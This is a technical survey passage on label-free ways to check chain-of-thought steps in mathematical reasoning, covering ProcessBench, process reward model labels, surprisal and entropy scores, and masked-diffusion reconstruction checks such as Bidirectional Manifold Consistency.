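# Checking chain-of-thought steps without labels, using the model's own probabilities

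## What it means to check a reasoning step without labels

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. For a mathematics problem, it typically has five to ten short steps, such as restating a condition or applying a formula. Any step can be wrong, and a wrong step usually causes errors in what follows. Programs that look for these mistakes mostly learn from labels, which come from a person or another program and mark steps or final answers as right or wrong. Label-free methods instead use what the language model learned in its own training, for instance by checking how much probability it assigns to a step.

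### Steps and first errors

A text has no fixed boundaries between reasoning steps, so researchers have to choose where to divide it. In mathematics, they commonly split at double line breaks. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) uses answers to general questions and treats each sentence as a step. Models differ considerably in how often they insert line breaks, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the line breaks from its solutions and used a language model to add new ones at logically complete points.

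One of their test cases asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly uses the cosine's 360° period to reduce 568° to 208°. Its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and so arrives at cos(−28°). The fourth step uses the fact that the cosine is an even function to rewrite this as cos 28°. That inference is valid, but the result is wrong because of the third step's error, so it is unclear whether the fourth step should count as correct. To avoid having to judge such cases, Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error, or for a report that there is none. Jacovi and colleagues likewise leave the logical correctness of later steps undefined. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect, which penalises a detector for accepting valid inferences from a false premise.

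Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Verify to Amplify*. A verifier h takes a problem x and the reasoning steps up to number ℓ. If the earlier steps are all correct, h should output YES when step ℓ follows from them and the problem, and NO otherwise. If an earlier step is faulty, either output is acceptable. Running h on longer and longer prefixes locates the first error at the smallest ℓ for which h outputs NO. A verifier can fail by accepting a faulty step or by rejecting a good one. Balcan and colleagues consider accepting a faulty step worse in high-stakes uses, because the system then builds on the mistake, whereas rejecting a good step often requires only another attempt.

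People still disagree about what counts as an error. Jacovi and colleagues separate factual from logical correctness. For example, a chain that misstates the population of Texas and then correctly compares that figure with California's contains a factual error but no logical one. Their annotators reached only modest agreement on logical steps (a Krippendorff's α of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Formal proof checkers don't resolve this either. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from the proof checker Lean and marks the first step that lacks a justification as an error, while the ProcessBench annotators count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In one *LeanPRM* example, the mathematics is sound, but the step gets the label "incorrect" because its Lean translation names a library lemma in the wrong form.

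### What a step score might be measuring

Checking whether a step is valid differs from predicting whether the final answer will be right. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found at least one flawed step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively). A model can also write a valid step and then make a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which evaluate the current step, from value models, which predict the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

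A written step may also fail to reflect the computation inside the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated at each step whether a model had already settled on its answer. They converted the hidden state (the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer) into probabilities over words, and checked whether the right answer had more than 30%. They then compared this with whether the written text had reached the answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised while the model went on writing. The measure concerns only timing, and a step written after the answer has settled can still be mathematically valid. A detector of invalid steps should pass such a step, but its verdict would not show how the model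 arrived at the answer.

### ProcessBench and AUROC

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models to problems from the four sets above. Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics located the first error in each solution, with reference solutions available to them. When they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the rest are probably a little more clear-cut than ordinary model output.

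A detector outputs a step number or "no error". On a flawed solution it scores only if it names the exact step. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on flawed solutions and b on flawless ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A detector that finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of flawless ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / 1.3, or about 55%. The ordinary average is 65%, but F1 is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two rates. A detector that passes every solution scores zero because it finds no errors. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human step labels averaged 56.5% over the four sets in 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini, with only a prompt to critique the solution, reached 87.9%.

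AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen erroneous case a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The cases can be steps or whole solutions, and the two versions are not comparable. AUROC measures ranking without a threshold, but locating the first error requires one, and small error rates compound over the steps of a solution. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, will pass a flawless eight-step solution only about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC over steps but a poor F1.

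### Where labelled verifiers get their supervision

The most direct source of step labels is human judgment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Labellers first had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and the researchers kept checking their work afterwards. The labellers knew the correct final answer, so their step labels are not independent of outcomes. Lightman and colleagues used the data to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step for correctness. When the PRM was used to pick the best of many candidate solutions, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems.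 They say the data collection was too expensive to repeat just to test their design choices.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labeller with sampling. A "completer" model writes N continuations from a given step to a final answer, and a program compares each answer with the known one. The step's hard label is 1 if any continuation is right, and its soft label is the fraction that are right. This takes a lot of computation. With N = 8 and about 440,000 solutions, it would require some 21 million continuations if solutions averaged six steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduced this number with a binary search for the first error. OmegaPRM samples from the middle of the chain, then looks later if some continuation succeeds and earlier if none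 does. The search assumes that a model never recovers from an error, which is often false.

The hard label has the same weakness. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of being labeled good when eight continuations are sampled, because only one of them has to reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect. With four continuations per step, their hard labels matched human judgment on 86% of 160 hand-checked GSM8K steps, and the match got worse with more continuations.

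Sampled labels also depend on which model does the sampling. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled the same human-marked steps from PRM800K with seven different samplers. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the F1 of the labels (a different measure from ProcessBench's F1) from 0.52 to 0.70. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than a general model with 32 billion. A strong sampler can recover from a faulty step, which is then labelled correct, and a weak one can fail after a good step, which is then labelled wrong. Wang and colleagues had found that larger samplers gave better labels, but they used a small sample of grade-school problems, and the harder PRM800K problems seem a fairer test. Xie and colleagues argue that validity is a property of the step itself. If so, a label that changes with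 the sampler also reflects something other than validity.

Outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer is right, take the least work to collect. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copies the outcome onto every step, labelling them all correct if the final answer is right and all incorrect if it is wrong. Because many of these labels are false, the model splits its probability between right, wrong and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. The training objective counts the buffer, at random, towards the step's label. The last step has no buffer and gets more weight because it tracks the outcome most closely.

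The ProcessBench results below all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The FreePRM figure is from Sun and colleagues, and the others are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Labels used in training | Training samples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% |
| Step labels from a larger model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5% |
| Sampled step labels (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 40.1% |
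| Sampled step labels (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9% |
| Outcome labels copied to steps (FreePRM, Math-Shepherd data) | not stated | 53.0% |

Human labels give the highest score with the fewest samples. When Zhang and colleagues instead used their models to pick the best of eight solutions, training on their own sampled labels worked slightly better than training on human ones (65.9% against 64.9%), as one would expect if sampling teaches a model to predict outcomes. FreePRM's score is surprising because Sun and colleagues discarded Math-Shepherd's step labels and did far better without them. The copied labels alone cannot explain this, because with a fifth of the data, F1 was 28.5% without the random buffer or the extra last-step weight and 49.1% with both. The scores also fluctuate as the data grows, falling to 41.7% at two fifths before reaching 53.0% with all of it, so the exact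 size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

### Where labels can enter a label-free method

Math-Shepherd uses no human annotation and FreePRM uses no step labels, as their titles indicate, but both still need the correct final answer to every training problem. A label-free score uses neither step labels nor outcome labels, and there are four places to check for either kind of label.

The most obvious way for a checking method to use labels is in training. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels by design, and so is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit on hidden states.

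Labels can also influence how a score is designed. A researcher who computes an untrained score at each of a model's dozens of layers and reports the best result has used the test labels to choose the layer. Choosing the weights in a combined score by their test results also uses labels, as does deciding after the fact that low values signal errors rather than high ones, which turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Sun and colleagues compared several weights for the last step by their ProcessBench F1, which rose from 34.3% at a weight of 1 to 49.1% at a weight of 3. If they chose 3 for that reason, they used human step labels to tune a method that has none in its training data.

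Choosing a threshold can also require labels. Zheng and colleagues tested some PRMs that output a number for each step, and for these they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the labelled GSM8K part of ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) instead fixes the threshold at 0.5, which requires no labels. Flagging a set share of steps, say the most suspicious 5%, requires none either, but the share is a guess at how common errors are.

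Finally, labels are used in evaluation, where they are unavoidable because nobody can find out whether a score tracks errors without them. This does no harm as long as the results are never used to adjust the method. The other uses, such as searching for the best layer or threshold, matter because a user in a field with no labelled steps cannot repeat that search and should expect lower accuracy than the published figure.

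### The assumption behind label-free scores

Without labels to connect a score to correctness, detectors rely on the assumption that correct steps are typical of what the model has learned and wrong steps are not. "Typical" can mean that the model gives the step a high probability, that it can rebuild the step when part of the text is missing, or that the step's hidden states are close to those of other steps. Unsupervised process reward models apply this idea to a verdict on the step by comparing the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect" after it.

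Using a model's probabilities to check a reasoning step assumes that wrong steps tend to be less probable than correct ones. This is plausible because language models learn to predict text in which much of the mathematics is right. But common mistakes also appear often in that text, and a correct step can be improbable because it is clever or oddly worded, so the assumption has to be tested empirically.

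## Flagging steps the model finds improbable or uncertain

A language model writes one token (a word, piece of a word, digit or symbol) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It can also compute these probabilities for text it didn't write, in a single pass. A checker built on them needs no labels or training, so it is the easiest label-free method to try.

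### Surprisal, entropy and the lowest token probability

Suppose a step has n tokens, and the model gives the t-th one the probability pₜ after reading the problem, the earlier steps and the step so far. The surprisal of that token is −log pₜ. Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, average it over the step:

S = −(1/n) Σ log pₜ

With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, a token at 0.2 adds 1.61, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e to the power S and ranks steps in the same order.

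Entropy depends on the whole distribution, not just on the token that the model wrote. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, compute it at each position as

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and then average Hₜ over the step. Entropy is the surprisal one should expect before seeing which token comes next. It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens compete. So surprisal measures how unlikely the written words were, while entropy measures how open the choice was, whatever the model then wrote. The two come apart when a model gives one token nearly all the probability but happens to draw another, which produces high surprisal at a low-entropy position.

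A third score is the lowest pₜ in the step. A wrong result may differ from the right one by a single digit, and the minimum picks out that digit no matter how predictable the surrounding tokens are.

Length distorts all of these scores unless one corrects for it. If every token has probability 0.9, a thirty-token step has a total surprisal of 3.16 and a six-token step has 0.63. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but dilutes single errors. If a wrong digit has probability 0.01 and every other token has 0.9, the mean surprisal is 0.86 in a six-token step and only 0.22 in a forty-token one. Real text probably dilutes errors more than this, because most of its tokens are nearly certain. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

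The minimum token probability has the opposite problem, since a longer step has more chances to contain a rare but harmless token. If one token in fifty is rare but harmless, a ten-token step has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-token step has a 64% chance. It makes more sense to compare a step's minimum with those of other steps of about the same length.

### A false step that looks safer than a true one

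A detector that flags steps with high mean surprisal can flag a correct step before a false one. In an example with invented probabilities, a correct step has six tokens, and the model gives one unusual word 0.2 and the other five tokens 0.9 each. The mean surprisal is (5 × 0.105 + 1.61) / 6, or 0.36. A false step, "17 × 24 = 418" (the right product is 408), also has six tokens, with the wrong digit at 0.6 and the rest at 0.9. Its mean surprisal is only 0.17. Ranking the steps by their lowest token probability gives the same wrong order, because the lowest is 0.2 in the correct step and 0.6 in the false one.

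Entropy may or may not do better, depending on how the model spreads probability over the tokens it didn't write. Suppose each position has only one alternative. The unusual word's alternative is a common synonym with probability 0.8, and the wrong digit's is the right digit with probability 0.4. Mean entropy is then 0.35 for the correct step and 0.38 for the false one, which is the right order by a small margin. If the 0.8 is instead spread evenly over ten synonyms, the correct step's entropy rises to 0.66 and the order is wrong again, even though the mathematics is the same.

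The general trouble is that surprisal estimates how probable a step is, while a checker needs the probability that the step is wrong. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(wrong | step) = P(step | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(step)

A small P(step) raises P(wrong | step) only if P(step | wrong) doesn't shrink in proportion. Odd wording lowers both, because an odd phrase is about as rare in wrong solutions as in right ones. Bold but correct steps can also be improbable, such as an unexpected substitution in an integral or a sentence that abandons a mistaken approach after several steps that confidently followed it.

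Mistakes can also be probable. The faulty ProcessBench step that claims cos θ = cos(180° − θ) resembles the standard identity sin θ = sin(180° − θ), so a model that has often seen the sine version could easily give the cosine version a high probability. Once the error is in the text, the steps that build on it become likely too. Rewriting cos(−28°) as cos 28° is routine, so surprisal may well fall just after the first error.

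A model that checks its own work has even less information to use. Under greedy decoding, it always writes the most probable token, so any mistaken token was also the most probable one at that position. The score can still show how close the alternatives were, but it can't be used to find low-ranked tokens because the model never writes them.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

A version of this problem occurs in density estimation for images, where models can give high likelihood to data unlike their training data, although researchers had hoped they would give it low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested three families of generative model trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) than to the object photographs. Similarly, models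 trained on clothing images gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and models trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to house numbers. The paper attributes the effect partly to the variances of the two datasets. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the effect as strongest when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

A formulaic sentence is simple in much the same sense, and its surprisal may be low because it contains so little. The analogy is limited because a reasoning error isn't a foreign dataset and text differs from pixels. Still, with images, a well-trained model's likelihood clearly failed for a purpose people had assumed it would serve.

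Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that high likelihood is the wrong test for normal data. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a mean surprisal of 0.105 per toss. But that sequence comes up only about three times in 100,000, and an ordinary sequence has around ten tails and a mean surprisal near 0.325. Such sequences form the "typical set", where normal data lie, and an all-heads sequence is suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The paper's test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the range found on normal data. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

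For reasoning steps, such a test could catch a model that has started to repeat itself, since repetition makes surprisal unusually low. It would be unlikely to catch the error in "17 × 24 = 418", whose mean surprisal of 0.17 is neither unusually high nor unusually low.

### Repairing the score

One fix is to compute the step's surprisal with and without the problem statement and use the difference as the score. An unusual word with probability 0.2 in both cases adds nothing to the score, so the correct step in the example is no longer suspicious. But the wrong digit's probability probably also stays near 0.6 in both cases, because the factors 17 and 24 appear in the step itself, so the false step isn't suspicious either. The method is better suited to catching a step that miscopies a number from the problem, since including the problem statement should make the right number more likely and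 the wrong one less likely.

Another option is a ratio between two models, usually a larger and a smaller one:

R = (1/n) Σ log (p_large / p_small)

Here a low R is a sign of an error. If both models give the unusual word a probability of 0.2, that word contributes log(0.2/0.2), or 0. If the smaller model gives the wrong digit 0.7 and the larger one gives it 0.6 (invented figures again), that token contributes log(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, and the false step correctly ranks as the worse one. This depends on the larger model being less prone to the mistake. Two models trained on much the same web pages may both make it, and a smaller model that spreads its probability over many digits may give the wrong one less probability than the larger model does, which would raise R. Choosing the pair of models by their accuracy on labelled steps also makes the method depend on labels.

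The checker could instead score only the decisive tokens, such as digits and operators. In the example, this removes the unusual word and leaves the correct step with 0.105 per token, while the wrong digit has 0.51. Finding the decisive tokens automatically is difficult because entropy is a poor guide to them. In *Mitigating Overthinking*, the high-entropy tokens were mainly transition words. *ARES* (2025) reports that punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy, while words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where the argument turns. *ARES* averages entropy over a short sliding window, which found reasoning-critical tokens better than single-token entropy did, though windows of 16 to 32 tokens were long enough to dilute the signal. Even a checker that scores the right tokens will miss a habitual mistake to which the model gives a probability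 of 0.95.

A less selective approach keeps the mean and adds the extreme value. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the score for an answer is

√( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

where F(z) is the share of tokens in a reference collection with entropy of z or less. Villani and colleagues found that the shape of the entropy distribution still separated factual from invented answers after they had removed the difference in means, so averaging does throw information away. Their standard reference collection consists of answers that a judge has marked as free of invention, which makes it a labelled method. The unlabelled version pools all answers, on the argument that if a fraction γ of them are bad, the reference curve is off by at most γ plus sampling error.

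That is reassuring when bad answers are rare, but on hard mathematics they are common. Only 24% of the Omni-MATH solutions that Wei and colleagues analysed were correct, so the error bound would be 0.76, which guarantees very little on a curve that runs from 0 to 1. Villani and colleagues also scored whole answers, so their results don't show how well the method would work on single steps.

### Tests on single steps

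Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the human labels in ProcessBench. They scored each step by the drop in mean entropy from the previous step, Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ, on the assumption that a good step should leave the model less uncertain. They compared correct steps with first errors in about 2,500 problems, excluding all steps after the first error, and computed the entropies with five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, about what guessing would give, and the mean scores for correct and wrong steps differed by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

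Two features of the design may have made the task harder. At least four of the five models are newer than ProcessBench, so they were processing solutions written by other models, and unfamiliar style adds noise to entropy. The published figures also use the change in entropy, and its level might be more informative. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored steps by the levels of perplexity, maximum probability and entropy. With a Qwen model, these measures reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63 on one set of exam questions but only 0.47 to 0.48 on a set of biology questions.

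Across whole chains, however, Wei and colleagues' entropy curves, averaged over many solutions, fall to lower values in correct chains than in incorrect ones for all five models. *ERR+* (2026) also found sharper declines in correct chains. These findings are compatible with the failure on single steps, because a small difference in averages becomes visible over thousands of chains but is mostly hidden by noise when a checker must judge a single step of one solution.

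### How evenly surprisal spreads over a chain

Some researchers have therefore looked at how evenly surprisal is spread over the steps, rather than how high it is. They start from the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, which is that people communicate best when they spread information evenly over an utterance. If reasoning works the same way, surprisal should be more even in correct chains than in incorrect ones.

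Kalhan and colleagues tested this on 60 GSM8K problems. Six models each wrote one solution to every problem, using greedy decoding. Four were ordinary instruction-following models, and the other two, the R1-Distill models, were trained on the output of a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. For each solution, the researchers computed the mean surprisal of each step, rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, and took their variance. They then subtracted the average variance of wrong solutions from that of correct ones.

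| Model | Accuracy | Variance of correct chains minus variance of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.7% | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.7% | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0% | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | −0.001 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.7% | +0.013 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 76.7% | +0.014 |

Kalhan and colleagues conclude that the direction of the signal depends on training. They find that correct chains are more even than incorrect ones in ordinary models, though this effect disappears as those models grow, and less even in the distilled models.

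It is a reasonable hypothesis that the direction of the gap depends on training, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The explanation depends on correct chains being more even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by the paper's own definition, +0.020 means they are less even. If the subtraction was meant to go the other way, the distilled models' positive values would also mean "more even". Either way, the gap has the same sign in both 1.5-billion-parameter models, so there is no reversal between them. A later table also gives the baseline gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B as +0.002, which is not statistically significant. The samples are also small, since 76.7% accuracy on 60 problems leaves only 14 wrong chains to average.

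Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, had earlier used entropy to measure evenness in three reasoning models. They sampled five chains per problem and compared different entropy scores for choosing one. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2025 competition, average accuracy was 40%. Accuracy rose to 48% when they chose the chain with the lowest entropy, 53% when they chose the one with the fewest abrupt jumps between neighbouring steps, and 52% when they chose the one with the most uneven entropy overall. Good chains therefore seemed to have entropy that changed smoothly from step to step but varied widely over the whole chain.

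This pattern does not hold across all of the paper's results. With Qwen3-8B on the same competition, the lowest-entropy chain was right 60% of the time against an average of 67%, so choosing the most confident solution was worse than choosing at random. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on another competition, HMMT 2025, the most even chains were right more often than the most uneven ones (27% against 18%). These competitions have few problems, so some of the variation is surely chance. Even so, a score is hard to use without labels if its relation to correctness changes direction between models or competitions.

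### Sampling answers after each step

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures uncertainty about the final answer instead of the next token. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes one chain. After each step, it also writes five short continuations that each end in an answer, and the score at that point is the entropy of those five answers. The entropy is 0 if all five agree and 0.67 if three give one answer and two give another. Zhao calls a chain monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

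On 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the monotone chains reached the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total drop in entropy from first step to last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy trajectory matters, rather than the size of the drop.

The flag is a weak error detector. It marks 79 of the 300 chains, 42 of them wrong, and misses the other 69 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59 over chains. Ranking the chains by length, shortest first, did as well on Zhao's measure of how error rates change as a system answers more questions. The gap in error rate between flagged and unflagged chains was 21.9 percentage points in the first run but averaged 9.1 over three further random seeds. It was 11.5 points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 33.3 on 500 harder MATH problems. Overall accuracy was about 90% in the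 full GSM8K run and 63% in the first run. Random sampling of problems would produce a much smaller difference, so something else in the set-up must have changed.

Zhao also reports that the results stay the same for any tolerance up to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the smallest difference between the resulting entropies is about 0.105, so a smaller tolerance can't change the result when all five answers are readable. Chains whose entropy is 0 from the start also count as "monotone", so the flag probably partly picks out easy problems.

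The method judges whole chains and needs about 25 extra continuations per problem, or some 1,500 tokens. Without step labels, Zhao couldn't test whether entropy rises at the faulty step. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a correct step that abandons a shared mistake can make five continuations that had agreed disagree, and a wrong step that all five build on can reduce the entropy to zero.

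Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study with four models on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. With Zhao's model, monotone chains were again more accurate, by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH. The size of the entropy drop was unrelated to correctness for this model on GSM8K, as Zhao had found, but on MATH the correlation was 0.41. The number of times entropy rose predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and test set. Checking only whether a chain was monotone was nearly useless for a distilled reasoning model, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains were. Cochran's 600-token limit, which cut off many of that model's long chains, may partly explain this.

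In all eight combinations, the entropy after the last step alone ranked chains better than the flag did. This entropy measures how far five sampled final answers agree, and it needs no sampling at earlier steps. Part of its advantage is circular, because Cochran graded the majority answer from those same five samples. When he instead graded the original chain's answer, on a smaller MATH sample, the AUROC of the last-step entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, still well above the flag's 0.54.

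## Hiding part of a solution and testing whether the model rebuilds it

The parts of a sound solution constrain one another, so a model that sees some of them should be able to work out the rest. This suggests a way to check a solution without using labels or the probability of the text. Researchers hide part of the text, have the model fill the gap, and treat a large difference from the original as a sign of error. They first did this with ordinary left-to-right models by hiding a number in the question. Newer models can fill in missing text anywhere, so researchers can now hide parts of the solution itself.

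### Recovering a hidden condition from the answer

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng and colleagues (2022) sample several candidate answers to a problem and test each one backwards. They add the candidate answer to the problem, replace one of the problem's numbers with an unknown, and ask the model to work out the unknown. A candidate earns a point each time the model recovers the original number, and they choose the candidate with the most points.

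In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns 9 × 2 = $18. If the check hides the 16 and supplies the $18, the model can compute 18/2 + 3 + 4 and get 16 back. If a faulty solution ends in $20, the same calculation gives 17, and the mismatch with the original 16 reveals the error.

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang et al., 2023) introduced FOBAR, which combines this check with voting. FOBAR scores each candidate answer by a weighted geometric mean of its share of the sampled forward solutions and its share of the successful backward checks. A popular answer therefore scores lower if the model can't recover the hidden numbers from it.

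Neither method needs labels, but both miss a mistake that the model makes in both directions. If the model overlooks the baking, the forward solution gives 13 × 2 = $26, the backward one gives 26/2 + 3 = 16, and the wrong answer passes. The check also tests only the final answer, so it can't locate the faulty step.

### Masked diffusion language models

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the text before it, whereas a masked diffusion language model uses the text on both sides. In training, a program picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1, replaces each token of a text with a mask symbol with probability t, and trains the model to predict the originals. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the training loss as

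L = E[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | masked text) ]

where the sum runs over the masked positions only. The factor 1/t makes up for the number of hidden tokens. At t = 0.1 only about a tenth of the tokens contribute, so each counts ten times as much as it would if the whole text were hidden.

To write an answer, the model starts with the question followed by a row of masks, often 256. At each denoising step it predicts all the masked positions at once. The decoder keeps some predictions, usually those with the highest probability, and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. Many systems fill the row from left to right in blocks of about 32 tokens, because quality falls when the decoder can choose positions from a much longer stretch. Most of the experiments below use two open models of this kind, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion.

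A standard decoder never changes a token once it has filled it in, so early mistakes stay. Some researchers train models to find these mistakes. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces some tokens of correct text with random ones and trains a second output to recognise the replacements. This training needs no human labels because the positions of the random tokens are already known, but a random token is probably much easier to recognise than a plausible arithmetic mistake. The methods below need no extra training.

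### Bidirectional Manifold Consistency

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Manifold*, propose Bidirectional Manifold Consistency (BMC), which checks a finished solution as follows:

1. Mask each token of the solution with probability 0.9. The question stays visible, and a 200-token solution keeps about 20 scattered tokens.
2. Let the model fill the gaps in 16 denoising steps. Writing a solution in the first place can take 1,024.
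3. Compare the rebuilt solution with the original on six scores.
4. Add up the six scores with weights.
5. Do this for four different random masks and combine the results.

Three of the six scores compare the wording of the original and rebuilt versions. Token accuracy is the share of masked tokens that the model restores exactly, character similarity depends on how many edits turn one version into the other, and semantic similarity is the cosine between their embeddings from a separate small model. Number retention is the share of the original's numbers that also appear in the rebuilt version. Final-answer match is 1 if both versions give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Intrinsic confidence is the model's highest probability at each masked position during rebuilding, averaged over those positions.

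Ruan and colleagues use several scores because each fails in obvious ways. Changing "Janet sells 9 eggs" to "Janet buys 9 eggs" reverses the meaning but keeps nearly every token. Changing "The answer is 18 dollars" to "81 dollars" changes the answer but leaves the semantic similarity at about 0.85, by their estimate. Replacing "calculate" with "compute" lowers token accuracy without changing the meaning.

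In Ruan and colleagues' examples, the correct solution to a problem about Janet's ducks scores 0.979, because the model restores the 16, the eggs and the $18 from a tenth of the text. A faulty solution to a problem about Jen's pay gives $268 instead of $310. The model rebuilds it with $278, and the solution scores 0.226. They explain this as the model moving the text towards a valid solution. But $278 is also wrong, so the example only shows that the faulty answer was unstable.

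### The link to likelihood

The general BMC score is the negative expected difference between a solution x and its rebuilt version x̂:

R(x) = −E[ D(x, x̂) ]

Ruan and colleagues first take D to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The original text is a distribution with all its weight on x, so D reduces to −log p(x | masked text), the surprisal of the hidden tokens. Averaged over masking rates, this gives

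R(x) = E[ log p(x | masked text) ] + constant

which is the negative of the training loss without the factor 1/t. With that factor, the average is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood of the whole text. Ruan and colleagues therefore call the BMC score a reweighted lower bound.

Without the 1/t weight, the average is no longer guaranteed to lie below the log-likelihood. For example, if the tokens of a text are independent and the model is perfect, the average is half of log p(x), which is higher because log p(x) is negative. It would still rank such texts in the right order, and a detector only needs the ranking. The more serious limit is that likelihood is a poor guide to correctness, for the reasons given in the previous section.

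A second argument is meant to justify comparing embeddings rather than exact tokens. It assumes that the log-likelihood changes by at most K times the distance between two embeddings, so if the original and rebuilt versions are within a distance ε, their likelihoods differ by at most a factor of e^(Kε). This assumption is least plausible for the tokens that matter most. "The answer is 18 dollars" and "The answer is 81 dollars" have similar embeddings, but a model should give them very different probabilities when the context includes nine eggs at $2 each. K must then be large, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

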